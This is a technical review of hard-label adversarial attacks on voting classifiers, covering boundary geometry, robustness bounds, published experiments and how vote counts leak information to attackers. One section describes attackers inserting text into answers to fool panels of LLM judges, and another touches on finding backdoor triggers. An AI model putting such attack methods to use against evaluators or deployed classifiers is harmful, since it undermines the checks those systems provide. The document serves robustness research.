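In a two-class vote, a typical point on the ensemble's boundary lies on the boundary of exactly one voter. Each voter's boundary is a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, and two such surfaces usually cross in a set with one dimension fewer again, so few points lie on both. Near a typical point, only one voter, called the pivotal voter, changes its label. For that change to flip the result, the other voters must be evenly split. With five voters, for example, two of the others are already wrong and two are still right.

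The ensemble's boundary is therefore made up of pieces of the voters' own boundaries. When HopSkipJump tests tiny random changes at a boundary point, the ensemble gives the same answers as the pivotal voter, as long as no change makes a second voter switch. The average then estimates the direction of that voter's boundary, although the attacker doesn't know which voter it is or that there are several.

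A vote has no gradient, but its boundary can still have a direction. Let $S_i(x')$ be voter $i$'s score for the wrong class minus its score for the right one, so that voter $i$ errs when $S_i$ is positive. A majority errs exactly when the median of these numbers is positive:

$$S(x') = \text{median}\big(S_1(x'), \dots, S_n(x')\big).$$

If the voters' scores change gradually, so does their median. Near a typical boundary point, the median is the pivotal voter's score. The guarantee Chen and colleagues proved for their label-only estimate therefore also applies to a voting ensemble wherever one voter remains pivotal throughout the range of the random changes.

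The smoothness of each piece depends on the voter it comes from. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of single networks' boundaries around CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and moved them farther from the images, and the training method mattered more than the network's design. The boundary of a vote among adversarially trained networks therefore probably has fairly flat pieces that meet at sharp edges.

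The even split has exceptions. If several voters share a piece of boundary, as trees with the same threshold do, they all switch at once and the rest need not be evenly split. With more than two classes, the pivotal voter may be wrong before it switches. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, two voters choose "cat", two choose "dog" and one chooses "bus", and the system breaks the tie in favour of "cat". If the fifth voter switches from "bus" to "dog", the result changes to "dog".

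### How much farther away the boundary can be

Let $r_i$ be the distance from the original input to the nearest input that voter $i$ mislabels, and sort these distances so that $r_{(1)} \le r_{(2)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$. Let $R$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the ensemble. If all $n$ voters start out right and $n$ is odd, then

$$R \ge r_{(m)}, \qquad m = \frac{n+1}{2}.$$

To prove this, take any altered input closer to the original than $r_{(m)}$. A voter can err there only if its distance is less than $r_{(m)}$, and at most $m-1$ voters have such a distance. So at least $n-(m-1) = m$ voters still give the correct label, and they form a majority, so the correct label wins. The argument works for any norm. It also works for any number of classes, because the wrong votes could not win even if they all agreed.

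Since $r_{(m)}$ is the middle distance, the vote is at least as robust as its median voter. Identical voters all err in the same places, so an ensemble of 25 copies of one voter is no more robust than that voter alone. A vote can also be less robust than its best member. If one voter has a distance of 3 and two identical voters have a distance of 1, the two weak voters outvote the strong one, and the ensemble's distance is 1.

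Jonas and Evans published another form of the same bound, in which a majority vote resists every change within a limit if a majority of its voters do so individually. They warn that this can badly underestimate the vote's robustness. In one test on handwritten digits, they used five networks, each trained to protect two of the ten digits against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They could certify 84.1% of images against an attack that had to fool all five networks, compared with 72.7% for a single network trained to protect every digit. They could certify almost no images for a majority vote of the five, probably because only one of them protects any given digit, which leaves the median voter weak.

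*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to votes in which some voters start out wrong or carry more weight. Its rule certifies the result only if the winning label would still win after every voter without a guarantee switched to the strongest rival label. A similar rule in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) adds up the members' weights, from the largest guaranteed distance to the smallest, until the sum exceeds half of the total weight. The ensemble's guarantee is the guaranteed distance of the last member added.

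A thought experiment by Mangal and colleagues shows how a vote can be guaranteed robust on more images than any of its members. Three voters are each guaranteed robust on 50 of 100 images: voter A on images 1 to 50, voter B on 26 to 75, and voter C on 1 to 25 and 51 to 75. Two voters cover each of the first 75 images, so the vote is guaranteed robust on all 75. That number would fall to 50 if the voters all covered the same 50 images, and to zero if their sets didn't overlap. Voters therefore need to differ, but a majority must still be robust on each image. Mangal and colleagues found this hard to achieve on realistic data.

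These guarantees are minimums. The true gain depends on the angles between the voters' boundaries. Suppose that all the boundaries are flat, that each is at an L2 distance $r$, and that the shortest paths to any two of them form an angle with cosine $c \ge 0$. The nearest point that fools $m$ voters is then at distance

$$R = r \sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)c}}.$$

If $c$ is 1, the boundaries coincide and voting adds no distance. If $c$ is 0, they are at right angles and $R = r\sqrt{m}$, which is 1.41 times $r$ for three voters and 3.6 times for 25. For any $c$ in between, $R$ never exceeds $r/\sqrt{c}$, however many voters the ensemble has. Devvrit and colleagues measured average cosines of about 0.2 to 0.5 between the perturbations that one attack found for pairs of robust networks. With three voters, those cosines would put the boundary 15% to 29% farther away, although the formula is only a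 rough guide to real networks.

Real boundaries may give the attacker more choice than flat ones. Around each image, Paiton and colleagues looked for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which a network's boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. An attacker who can't use the shortest path to each voter's boundary may therefore find a slightly longer path that fools several voters at once.

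The effect of voting also depends on the norm. Calzavara and colleagues show that if the smallest attacks on different voters change separate features, the attacker can add them together. The L2 size of the sum is the square root of the summed squares of the $m$ smallest distances, while its L-infinity size is the largest of those distances, $r_{(m)}$. In that case, a vote is exactly as robust as its median voter in L-infinity, no matter how many voters there are. Attacks on image networks often change every pixel, so attacks on different voters overlap and this result doesn't carry over directly.

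### Three voters in a plane

Suppose an input has just two values, $a$ and $b$, and the original is at (0, 0). Voter A errs where $a \ge 1$, voter B where $b \ge 1$, and voter C where $a \le -1$. Each voter's error region is at distance 1 from the original. A and C can't err together, so the ensemble errs in only two regions: where $a \ge 1$ and $b \ge 1$, and where $a \le -1$ and $b \ge 1$. The nearest points in these regions are the corners (1, 1) and (−1, 1), both at an L2 distance of 1.41, which is 41% above the lower bound of 1. In L-infinity, the corners are at distance 1, so voting doesn't increase the distance.

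A label-only attack can find the corner. Suppose that it starts from the mislabelled point (3, 2).

1. A binary search towards the original stops at (1.5, 1), at distance 1.80. Voter A still errs there, C is right, and B is pivotal.
2. Small random changes get the wrong label if they raise $b$ and the correct label if they lower it. Their average points straight up, at right angles to B's boundary.
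3. A step of 0.5 in that direction leads to (1.5, 1.5). A second binary search towards the original ends at (1, 1), the nearest point that fools the ensemble.

The estimate also points in the right direction at the corner itself, (1, 1). Only the quarter of random directions that raise both values get the wrong label. A's and B's boundaries contribute equally to the average, so it lies along the diagonal, directly away from the original. It is about 30% shorter than the average at a flat boundary, so the attacker needs more queries to estimate the direction as accurately.

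### When corners slow an attack

The step of 0.5 was a lucky choice. Under its own rule, HopSkipJump would first try a step as long as the current perturbation, which here is 1.80. That step leads to (1.5, 2.80), which is still mislabelled, so the attack keeps it. The next search stops on voter A's boundary at (1, 1.87), which is farther from the original than the previous boundary point. A is now pivotal, so the attack steps sideways, overshoots the corner again and returns to B's boundary.

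*CGBA* (2023) describes an attack that avoids this backward step. It searches along a semicircle between the original and the current boundary point, rather than along a straight line, so every new point is closer to the original than the current one. The table gives the distances for both methods in the three-voter example, where the minimum distance is 1.41. They were calculated with exact directions instead of estimates.

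| Rounds completed | HopSkipJump's step rule | Semicircle search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.48 |

After ten rounds, HopSkipJump's rule is still 11% above the minimum and the semicircle search is 5% above it. If voter B were the whole system, HopSkipJump's rule would get within 2% of the minimum in three rounds from the same starting point. The corner therefore makes the attack use more queries but doesn't stop it. An attacker could also try several step lengths and keep the best, which would take one binary search per length.

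The delay occurs because each round reveals only one voter's boundary, while the best point depends on several. The pivotal voter also limits RayS and its successors, even though they don't estimate directions. They shrink a perturbation until the label changes back, which happens when the pivotal voter switches, so a sign flip that helps only against other voters brings no visible gain.

More voters can make the corners sharper. Suppose 25 voters all classify the input correctly, and their boundaries are flat, equally far from the input and at right angles to one another. The nearest successful point is then a corner where 13 boundaries meet. Only one random direction in 8,192 from that corner leads to the wrong label, so HopSkipJump's first batch of 100 queries would almost always return only correct labels. An attack would rarely get close enough to the corner for this to happen, since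 its random changes are tiny, but it would still have to balance 13 voters while seeing only one voter's boundary at a time.

Smoothness assumptions fail at such corners. At (1, 1), the gradient of the median jumps from one voter's direction to another's, so Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't apply. The line from the original meets both pieces of the boundary there at 45 degrees, not at the right angle the theorem predicts.

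Cheng and colleagues give a second convergence bound for Opt attack, which applies when the distance to the boundary varies continuously with direction but has kinks. The upper bound on the number of iterations is then proportional to $d^2/\delta^3$, instead of $d/\delta^2$ for a smooth boundary. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't prove that an attack on a boundary with corners must be slower. Chen and colleagues only conjectured that the number of queries an attack needs depends on the boundary's smoothness.

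Some attacks try to adapt to the boundary's shape. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimates the boundary's curvature from labels, and Liu and colleagues describe TtBA, which uses signs of curvature to escape poor solutions. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) considers the simpler remedy of shortening the steps until the boundary looks flat. This works on a smooth curve but not at a corner, which looks equally sharp at every scale.

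An attack can also settle in the wrong overlap. If voter C's boundary in the example moves from −1 to −1.2, the left-hand corner is at distance 1.56 instead of 1.41. The two error regions don't touch, so an attack that starts in the left one and follows its boundary will finish at a distance 10% above the true minimum. Restarting from several different images reduces this risk but takes more queries.

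Decision trees provide some evidence that rugged boundaries can trap label-only attacks. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) compared the perturbations that attacks found with the exact minimum, calculated from the trees. On an ensemble that classified handwritten digits with 200 trees per class, HopSkipJump's L-infinity perturbations averaged 8.36 times the minimum, and Sign-OPT's averaged 13.93 times. A search designed for trees, with access to the whole model, got within 2.07 times the minimum. On an ensemble trained to be robust, HopSkipJump's average was only about 1.4 times the minimum.

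These ensembles add up scores instead of counting votes, and even a single tree has a boundary full of corners. The results therefore suggest that corners can leave an attack far from the minimum, but they don't measure the effect of voting. A vote among neural networks with smooth boundaries should have corners only where the pivotal voter changes, so an attack may end much closer to the minimum.

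## How well have hard-label attacks done against classifiers that vote?

Hard-label attacks have beaten several kinds of voting classifier within a few thousand queries. These results are hard to interpret because most of the experiments changed something besides the voting rule, and because a failed attack may have missed a small perturbation that would have worked. Most of the results also date from 2018 to 2021, before the fastest current attacks existed.

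### A random forest on black-and-white digits

In 2019, Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a model with no gradients, a random forest trained on MNIST, which is a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Before an image reaches the forest, the system turns pixels above a brightness threshold white and those below it black. The attacker submits ordinary greyscale images and gets back only a digit. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the forest labelled 96% of unaltered test images correctly with the threshold at 0.1 and 94.5% with it at 0.5.

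Chen and colleagues built the forest with scikit-learn's default settings, which made it a majority-vote ensemble in effect, even though scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities instead of counting votes. A tree's probability for a class is the share of that class among the training samples in the leaf that the input reaches, according to a mailing-list thread, *random forests and multil-class probability*. The defaults for version 0.18, listed in scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier*, set no limit on a tree's depth, so a tree normally keeps splitting until each leaf holds only one class. Mueller (2017) points out in *Random forest prediction probability value is limited to a single decimal point* that each leaf then gives one class a probability of 100%. The average across trees is therefore each class's share of the votes. Version 0.18 grew ten trees by default,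 but Chen and colleagues don't say which version they used.

At the lower threshold, HopSkipJump fooled the forest on about 96% of images with 1,000 queries and an L2 distance of at most 3. This distance limit was so loose that an attacker hardly needed to search. Raising a black pixel from 0 to just over 0.1 turns it white, and doing this to all 784 pixels takes an L2 distance of only about 2.8. The attacker can therefore turn any digit into an all-white image, which the forest always gives the same label. That label is wrong for roughly nine digits out of ten.

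The threshold of 0.5 makes a better test because switching a fully black or fully white pixel then takes a change of 0.5, so an L2 distance of 3 can switch only about 36 of the 784 pixels. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, and after 25,000 it had fooled the forest within that distance on 99% of images. Boundary Attack was still at a median of 5 after 25,000 queries. On an ordinary neural network trained on the same digits, Boundary Attack had almost caught up by 20,000 queries, with a median of 1.50 against HopSkipJump's 1.48. Chen and colleagues suggest that, on the forest, Boundary Attack wasted queries on its random walk, while HopSkipJump used them to estimate a direction.

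Much of the difficulty probably came from the black-and-white conversion. More than 91% of MNIST pixels are either above 0.9 or below 0.1, so changing any of them by less than 0.4 has no effect when the threshold is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues calculated the exact minimum perturbation for forests that take the original pixel values, and it averaged only 0.018 in L2 on 100 MNIST digits. The comparison is rough because their forests add up leaf values and differ from Chen and colleagues' in other ways. Chen and colleagues also didn't attack a single tree behind the same conversion, which would have isolated the effect of the vote.

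### One network voting on noisy copies

Region-based classification takes a vote from a single network by having it label random points in a small cube around the input and returning the most common label. Chen and colleagues used HopSkipJump to attack a version of this defence on MNIST. With 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 82% of images within an L-infinity distance of 0.3, and on 93% within an L2 distance of 3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for defences of this kind.

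The same experiment tested two other defences. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, which mainly hides the gradients. HopSkipJump fooled the distilled network on 86% of images within the same L-infinity limit, using 1,000 queries. It fooled an adversarially trained network on only 11% of images, even with 50,000 queries. Voting on noisy copies was therefore about as weak as hiding the gradients. This is expected from the geometry of voting, because the votes all come from the same network and tend to be wrong in the same places.

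Chen and colleagues found that the vote did cause the attacker one problem, because it made HopSkipJump's binary search unstable. The system draws new random points for every query, so an image close to the boundary can get different labels when the attacker submits it twice. They fixed this by stopping each search once the gap had shrunk to 1% of the line, rather than the usual L2 setting of about 0.005%. A search then takes 7 queries instead of 15 and mostly avoids the zone where the labels are random. The attack still converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary networks.

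Randomness can do more damage when it affects every query. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) changed a fixed share of a classifier's labels at random and ran HopSkipJump on MNIST. When 5% of the labels were wrong, the attack's median perturbation was nearly four times as large as with reliable labels, and at 10% it was six times as large. A single wrong label sends a binary search into the wrong half of the line, and the search can't get back. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, a 15-query search has a 46% chance of avoiding an error.

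An attacker could send each query three times and take the majority answer. This helped, but at 10% noise the median perturbation was still more than double its noise-free size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead built the uncertainty into the search. Their attack, PopSkipJump, keeps a probability for each possible position of the boundary along the line and for each possible noise level. It queries the point whose answer should tell it the most, updates the probabilities and repeats. It then uses the estimated noise to decide how many random vectors it needs to find the boundary's direction. If each answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and nothing else changes, their formula gives

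$$n = \frac{n_0}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2},$$

where $n_0$ is the number needed when every answer is reliable. With 10% wrong answers, the attacker needs 1.56 times as many vectors. PopSkipJump's median perturbation stayed the same at all three noise levels, and it used about 1.4 times as many queries as HopSkipJump at 10%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested defences that randomise the input or the network, and found that these gave almost no extra protection against hard-label attacks. Voting classifiers should usually be even easier to attack, because voting averages out the noise except where the result is close. A vote among fixed voters, such as the trees in a forest, is deterministic unless it breaks ties at random.

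### Comparing one vote with three

Measuring what voting adds requires attacking the same kind of classifier with and without it. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) includes such a comparison for nearest-neighbour classifiers, in which the voters are stored training examples instead of classifiers. A one-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example, while a three-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the three closest.

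Yang and colleagues ran Opt attack on nine two-class datasets, with 100 correctly labelled inputs for each classifier, and measured perturbations in L-infinity. They also built a white-box attack that divides the input space into regions where the label is constant, then finds the nearest point in a region with the wrong label. For one neighbour, it can check every region and find the exact minimum. For three neighbours, it checks only 50 regions, so the true minimum may be smaller than the perturbation it finds. Three of the datasets illustrate the range of results:

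| Dataset | One neighbour, Opt attack | One neighbour, exact minimum | Three neighbours, Opt attack | Three neighbours, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.143 | 0.078 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.251 | 0.070 | 0.261 | 0.097 |
| Fourclass | 0.124 | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.096 |

The hard-label Opt attack exaggerated how robust both classifiers were and may have hidden some of the benefit of voting. With one neighbour, its perturbations were 1.4 to 4.8 times the exact minimum, and with three they were 1.2 to 3.3 times what the white-box attack found. Moving from one neighbour to three raised Opt attack's average perturbation on seven of the nine datasets, by at most 30%, and lowered it slightly on the other two. The white-box results rose on all nine, by 7% to 123%.

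The same study compared single decision trees with random forests. Opt attack needed a larger perturbation for the forest than for the single tree on eight of the nine datasets. On Covtype, a dataset about forest cover, the average rose from 0.083 to 0.233. The exact minimum for the single tree was 0.051, but Yang and colleagues could not calculate one for the forest. Their white-box attack, limited to 100 regions, did better than Opt attack on five datasets and worse on four. The forest may be more robust, but Opt attack may also have exaggerated its advantage by failing to find small perturbations. These forests also add up the values in their leaves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

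### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can overestimate the distance to the boundary but not underestimate it, because any successful perturbation is at least as large as the smallest one that exists. Measured robust accuracy is likewise an upper bound on true robust accuracy, even if a tester runs several attacks and counts an image as robust only when all of them fail.

An attack that has stopped improving may still be far from the minimum. Cheng and colleagues used Opt attack on two ensembles of gradient-boosted trees, which classify by adding up scores rather than voting. One was trained on MNIST and had an accuracy of 98.09%, and the other was trained on HIGGS, a two-class particle physics dataset. The next table shows the average L2 distance at three stages of each attack.

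| Dataset | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.611 after 5,125 queries | 0.558 after 11,858 | 0.551 after 32,230 |
| HIGGS | 0.346 after 4,229 queries | 0.218 after 11,139 | 0.170 after 29,598 |

On HIGGS, the attack was still making progress when it ended. On MNIST, the last 20,000 queries reduced the distance by only about 1%, but the minimum could still be well below 0.55. For a different boosted ensemble on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues calculated an average minimum of 0.043 in L2, while Sign-OPT's perturbations averaged 1.20 and HopSkipJump's 1.45, about 28 and 34 times as large. The 0.043 figure doesn't apply to the ensemble that Cheng and colleagues attacked, but the comparison shows how much a hard-label attack can overestimate the minimum.

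The size of the error varies widely, so testers can't simply correct for it. HopSkipJump's L-infinity perturbations were 15% above the minimum on a small breast-cancer dataset, but its L2 perturbations were about 4.5 times the minimum on an MNIST ensemble trained to resist attacks.

### Three robust networks that vote

Devvrit and colleagues also ran a hard-label attack on their vote of three CIFAR-10 networks, again with a limit of about 8/255, and compared it with white-box attacks on the same vote. One network was trained with standard adversarial training, and the other two with the variants TRADES and MART, which use different training objectives. If all three networks disagreed, the ensemble picked one of their labels at random.

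The hard-label attack was RayS, which *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* still describes as a standard benchmark in 2026. Devvrit and colleagues ran it on about 2,500 images but don't report its query budget. They also ran two white-box attacks based on AutoAttack, a set of strong gradient attacks. The first attacked the sum of the networks' scores, which had been the usual way to test a vote. The second attacked the networks one at a time. The table shows the robust accuracy of three ensembles under each attack.

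| Attack | Three TRADES networks | Two TRADES, one standard | One of each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, labels only | 62.6% | 61.6% | 62.57% |
| White-box, on summed scores | 58.85% | 64.95% | 65.22% |
| White-box, on the weakest voter | 54.9% | 56.03% | 57.32% |

At each step, the attack on the weakest voter checks whether the majority is still right. If so, it looks at the voters still choosing the correct label, picks the one that gives that label the lowest probability, and takes one gradient step against it. The targeted voter may change from one step to the next. A hard-label attacker can't do this, because the label doesn't show which voters are still right or how close each one is to switching.

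Robust accuracy for the mixed ensemble was about five points higher under RayS than under this attack, so RayS missed a small enough perturbation on roughly one image in twenty. Voting may have contributed to these failures, since RayS makes no visible progress until the pivotal voter switches. But hard-label attacks also do poorly against single networks with adversarial training, and Devvrit and colleagues didn't run RayS on the networks separately, so their experiment can't establish how much of the gap is due to voting.

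More surprisingly, the attack on summed scores fooled the mixed ensemble less often than RayS did, even though it had full access to all three networks. It did worse because it targeted the sum of the networks' scores instead of the majority vote. One overconfident network can change which class has the highest total score, but it has only one of the three votes. RayS avoids this problem because it tests the ensemble's actual answer.

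Choosing the wrong target weakens an attack even more when the attack seeks the smallest possible change. Devvrit and colleagues tested one such attack, FAB, which looks for a point just past the boundary. The mixed ensemble still labelled 77.05% of images correctly when FAB targeted the summed scores, but only 59.63% when it targeted the weakest voter. At a point just past the boundary of the sum, two networks usually still classify the image correctly.

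RayS exposed the problem only when the voters differed. With three TRADES networks, the sum and the vote usually fail together, so the summed-score attack worked well and beat RayS by almost four points. On the mixed ensemble, RayS was ahead by 2.65 points, while the sampling error on 2,500 images is about two points either way. RayS was also ahead, by 3.35 points, on two TRADES networks and one standard network. A hard-label attack is therefore a useful check on a white-box test, because a white-box attack has a flaw if an attack that uses only labels does better.

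The three RayS results, however, are within sampling error of one another, so they don't show which ensemble was best. Under the strongest white-box attack, the mixed ensemble was 2.4 points ahead of the three TRADES networks.

### What the vote gained from different voters

Under AutoAttack, the individual networks had robust accuracies of 46.94% for standard training, 54.08% for TRADES and 54.86% for MART. The mixed vote reached 57.32%, about 2.5 points above its best member. A vote of three TRADES networks reached 54.9%, less than one point above a single one. The same three networks had seemed to gain more than three points in an earlier round with weaker attacks, so the stronger attack removed most of that gain.

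Devvrit and colleagues measure how much two voters differ by averaging the cosine between the perturbations that fool each of them separately. With projected gradient descent as the attack, the average was 0.485 for two TRADES networks, 0.365 for TRADES and MART, and 0.2 for TRADES and the standard method.

Networks trained by the same method usually had more similar perturbations, but two networks with standard adversarial training had an average cosine of only 0.24. If the cosine is a useful measure, a vote among three such networks should gain more than a vote among three TRADES networks. It did in the earlier round of attacks, where the standard trio gained about five points over a single member and the TRADES and MART trios gained about three each. This is limited evidence, and the attacks on single networks were not identical to the attacks on the votes.

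A low cosine also doesn't guarantee that the voters fail on different inputs, since some other perturbation may fool both. Devvrit and colleagues therefore chose voters with a more direct test. They made adversarial examples for each network in a pool of seven and counted how many of them each possible trio still labelled correctly by majority vote. This takes much less computation than attacking all 35 trios.

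This ranking agreed moderately well with the ranking from full attacks. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.53 for one attack and 0.50 for the other. In each of three runs, the best trio was among the top three. That trio reached a robust accuracy of 59.84%, only about two points above the 57.6% that its strongest member reached alone.

More recent hard-label tests of voting networks are hard to find. Attacks such as ADBA and DPAttack need far fewer queries than RayS on undefended networks, but they have done little better than RayS on single adversarially trained networks. Replacing RayS with one of them might therefore change the 2020 result less than their performance on undefended networks suggests.

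### Panels of language models

Some systems use a language model to judge other models' answers, and an attacker may add text to an answer to raise its grade. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested panels of different models that judge by majority vote. Attacks without access to the model's internals succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a single small model, Gemma-3-4B. The success rate fell to 19.3% against a panel of seven models.

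This is a much larger improvement than any of the image ensembles achieved, but it is measured against the most vulnerable open-weight model in the study. A vote depends on its middle members, so replacing one weak judge with a panel of mostly stronger ones would reduce the success rate even if voting itself added nothing. It would be fairer to compare the panel with its typical member. If seven judges each failed independently 35% of the time, for instance, an attack would fool the majority about 20% of the time.

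The judges' failures are unlikely to be independent, since Maloyan found that attacks made for one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time. The thesis discusses the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that a majority becomes more accurate as it grows if its members err independently and are each right more than half the time. Gemma-3-4B did not meet the accuracy condition, and Maloyan credits the improvement for that model to the panel's variety.

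How well the 19.3% predicts a hard-label attacker's success depends on how the attack texts were made. If the attacker tuned them on a single judge, the figure measures how well they transfer to the others. An attacker who could revise the text using only the panel's verdicts would be searching for weaknesses that a majority of judges share, and could succeed more often.

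## How much does a published vote count add to the label?

With two classes, a label carries at most 1 bit of information. A count over $n$ voters has $n+1$ possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, which is 2.58 bits for five voters, 6.67 for 101 and 9.97 for 1,000. More classes raise both limits. Five voters choosing among ten classes can split their votes in 2,002 ways, so the counts carry up to 10.97 bits, compared with up to 3.32 for the winning label.

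### Why bits understate the gain

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), a paper on attacks on language models, defines the bits a query leaks as the mutual information between the answer and whatever the attacker wants to learn. This is the average amount by which the answer reduces the attacker's uncertainty. An attacker who must identify one of $H$ possibilities needs $\log_2 H$ bits, so the number of queries is at least $\log_2 H$ divided by the most bits one answer can carry. *Spore* (2026), on extracting private data from language models, uses a bound of the same form, in which an attacker needs $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits to reduce the error rate to $\epsilon$.

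An attacker needs about 10 bits of information to identify one of 1,000 possibilities. That takes at least ten queries if each returns a two-class label, four if each returns a vote count from five voters, and two if each returns a count from 101 voters. By this estimate, publishing the count from five voters could reduce the number of queries an attacker needs by at most about 60%.

But the calculation assumes that every label provides a full bit, which is true only when the attacker considers both labels equally likely. An attacker who is already 99% sure of the label gets only 0.08 bits from it on average. The label never changes far from the decision boundary, so it provides no information there. The vote count still can. Suppose that five voters all label a photograph "cat", and that half of an attacker's small changes remove one vote from "cat" while the other half remove none. The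 label is always "cat", so it provides no information, but the count is equally likely to be four or five, so it provides one bit.

Two sets of answers can also look equally informative but differ greatly in usefulness. Hwang (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, gives an example involving backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a classifier that appear when the input contains a particular trigger. Hwang constructed two families of classifiers and asked how many label queries are needed to find a working trigger. Every query has the same distribution of returned labels in both families, but the number of queries needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible classifiers in one family and in direct proportion to that number in the other. With 1,000 possible classifiers, that means roughly ten queries in the first family and a thousand in the second.

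The two families differ in which classifiers return the same label, so each answer rules out many candidates in one family and few in the other. Hwang confirmed the predicted query budgets on trained CIFAR-10 networks. The value of a vote count likewise depends on whether losing a vote means the attack is moving towards an input that fools the majority, which the number of possible counts doesn't determine.

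### A staircase of votes

As an attacker moves away from the original input, the share of voters that err stays constant until the path crosses a voter's boundary, then rises by $1/n$. The label changes only once, when a majority errs. The calculations in this part and the next follow from the voting rule and are not experimental results.

The steps are more useful when they are closer together. Suppose the voters' boundaries are spread evenly over the first three units of a path. Three voters give one step per unit, so a probe of length 0.01 changes the count about one time in a hundred. With 300 voters there is a step every 0.01 units, and the same probe usually changes the count. A count from three voters is therefore nearly useless to an attacker who makes tiny probes, while a count from hundreds is close to a smooth score. This works only if the voters have different boundaries, because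 300 copies of one voter would all switch at the same point.

A decision tree's output also has flat steps, since it changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. Attackers therefore need changes large enough to cross a threshold, rather than infinitesimal ones. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, developed a fast way to calculate how finite changes affect a tree ensemble's output, but their methods require access to the trees themselves.

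An attacker who can only query the system can smooth its stepwise output by adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers. Suppose five voters each err on 10% of the noisy copies, independently of one another, and a change to the photograph would raise each voter's error rate to 12%. The average vote share for the wrong label rises from 10% to 12%, but the chance that a majority errs rises only from 0.9% to 1.4%. To detect the increase with a margin of two standard errors, an attacker needs about 390 queries for each version of the photograph with the count and about 2,700 with the label. The label therefore requires about seven times as many queries, well above the factor of 2.58 suggested by comparing the maximum number of bits in each answer.

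The difference grows quickly with more voters. With 25 voters, an attacker who sees the count can detect the improvement with about 80 queries per point. The majority vote is wrong on only about one noisy copy in six million, so an attacker who sees only the label would almost always see "cat".

### Where the count helps and where it misleads

The three-voter example shows how a count can guide an attack from the original input. Voter A errs where $a \ge 1$, B where $b \ge 1$ and C where $a \le -1$, and the original is at (0, 0). An attacker tries one step of length 1 in each of the four directions:

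| Input | Voter that errs | Votes for the right label | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | 2 of 3 | Right |
| (−1, 0) | C | 2 of 3 | Right |
| (0, 1) | B | 2 of 3 | Right |
| (0, −1) | None | 3 of 3 | Right |

An attacker who sees only labels gets the same label for all four steps. The vote count shows that three of the steps each flip one vote, so the attacker can try those three in pairs. The steps that fool A and B add up to (1, 1), one of the two nearest inputs that fool the ensemble. The steps that fool B and C add up to the other, (−1, 1).

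No input can fool both voters in the third pair, A and C, because the steps that fool them cancel out. An attacker can't distinguish this pair from the other two by the vote count. An attacker who gains a vote by moving right and keeps going in that direction will never gain another.

The count also doesn't show how far the input must move before another voter errs. If voter B erred only where $b \ge 5$, the count at (1, 0) would still be two to one, but the nearest input that fools the ensemble would be 5.1 units from the original instead of 1.41.

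Once an attack reaches the boundary, the vote count usually stops helping. Near a typical boundary point, only the pivotal voter changes its vote, so with two classes the count changes exactly when the label does. The count would therefore add no information to the labels HopSkipJump gets from its tiny random probes.

The count does add information at corners. At (1, 1), the label turns wrong only if a probe fools both A and B, but the count also changes if a probe fools just one of them. For an input with many values, estimating the direction at such a corner with the count takes about two-thirds as many queries as estimating it equally well with the label. At the extreme corner described earlier, where 13 voters' boundaries meet, the label would require about 630 times as many queries as the count, though an attack would rarely get that close. With the count, each of the 13 voters adds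 its own direction to the average, so the estimate is as easy as at a flat boundary.

### Full scores, one score and no score

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured how attacks perform when each answer gives the attacker less information. They attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that labels 78% of ordinary images correctly. Each attack tried to make the network assign a randomly chosen class to an image, and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05.

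| What each query returned | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Winning label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Winning label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

With all the probabilities, the attacker estimates which way to change the image from $B$ random vectors $u_i$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{\sigma B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} P_t(x' + \sigma u_i)\, u_i .$$

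Here $P_t$ is the probability of the target class, $\sigma$ is 0.001 and $B$ is 50. The formula resembles HopSkipJump's average, but it weights each vector by a probability instead of $+1$ or $-1$, so the estimate works anywhere, not only at the boundary. The attack then moves every pixel value a small step in the direction $\hat{g}$ indicates and repeats the process.

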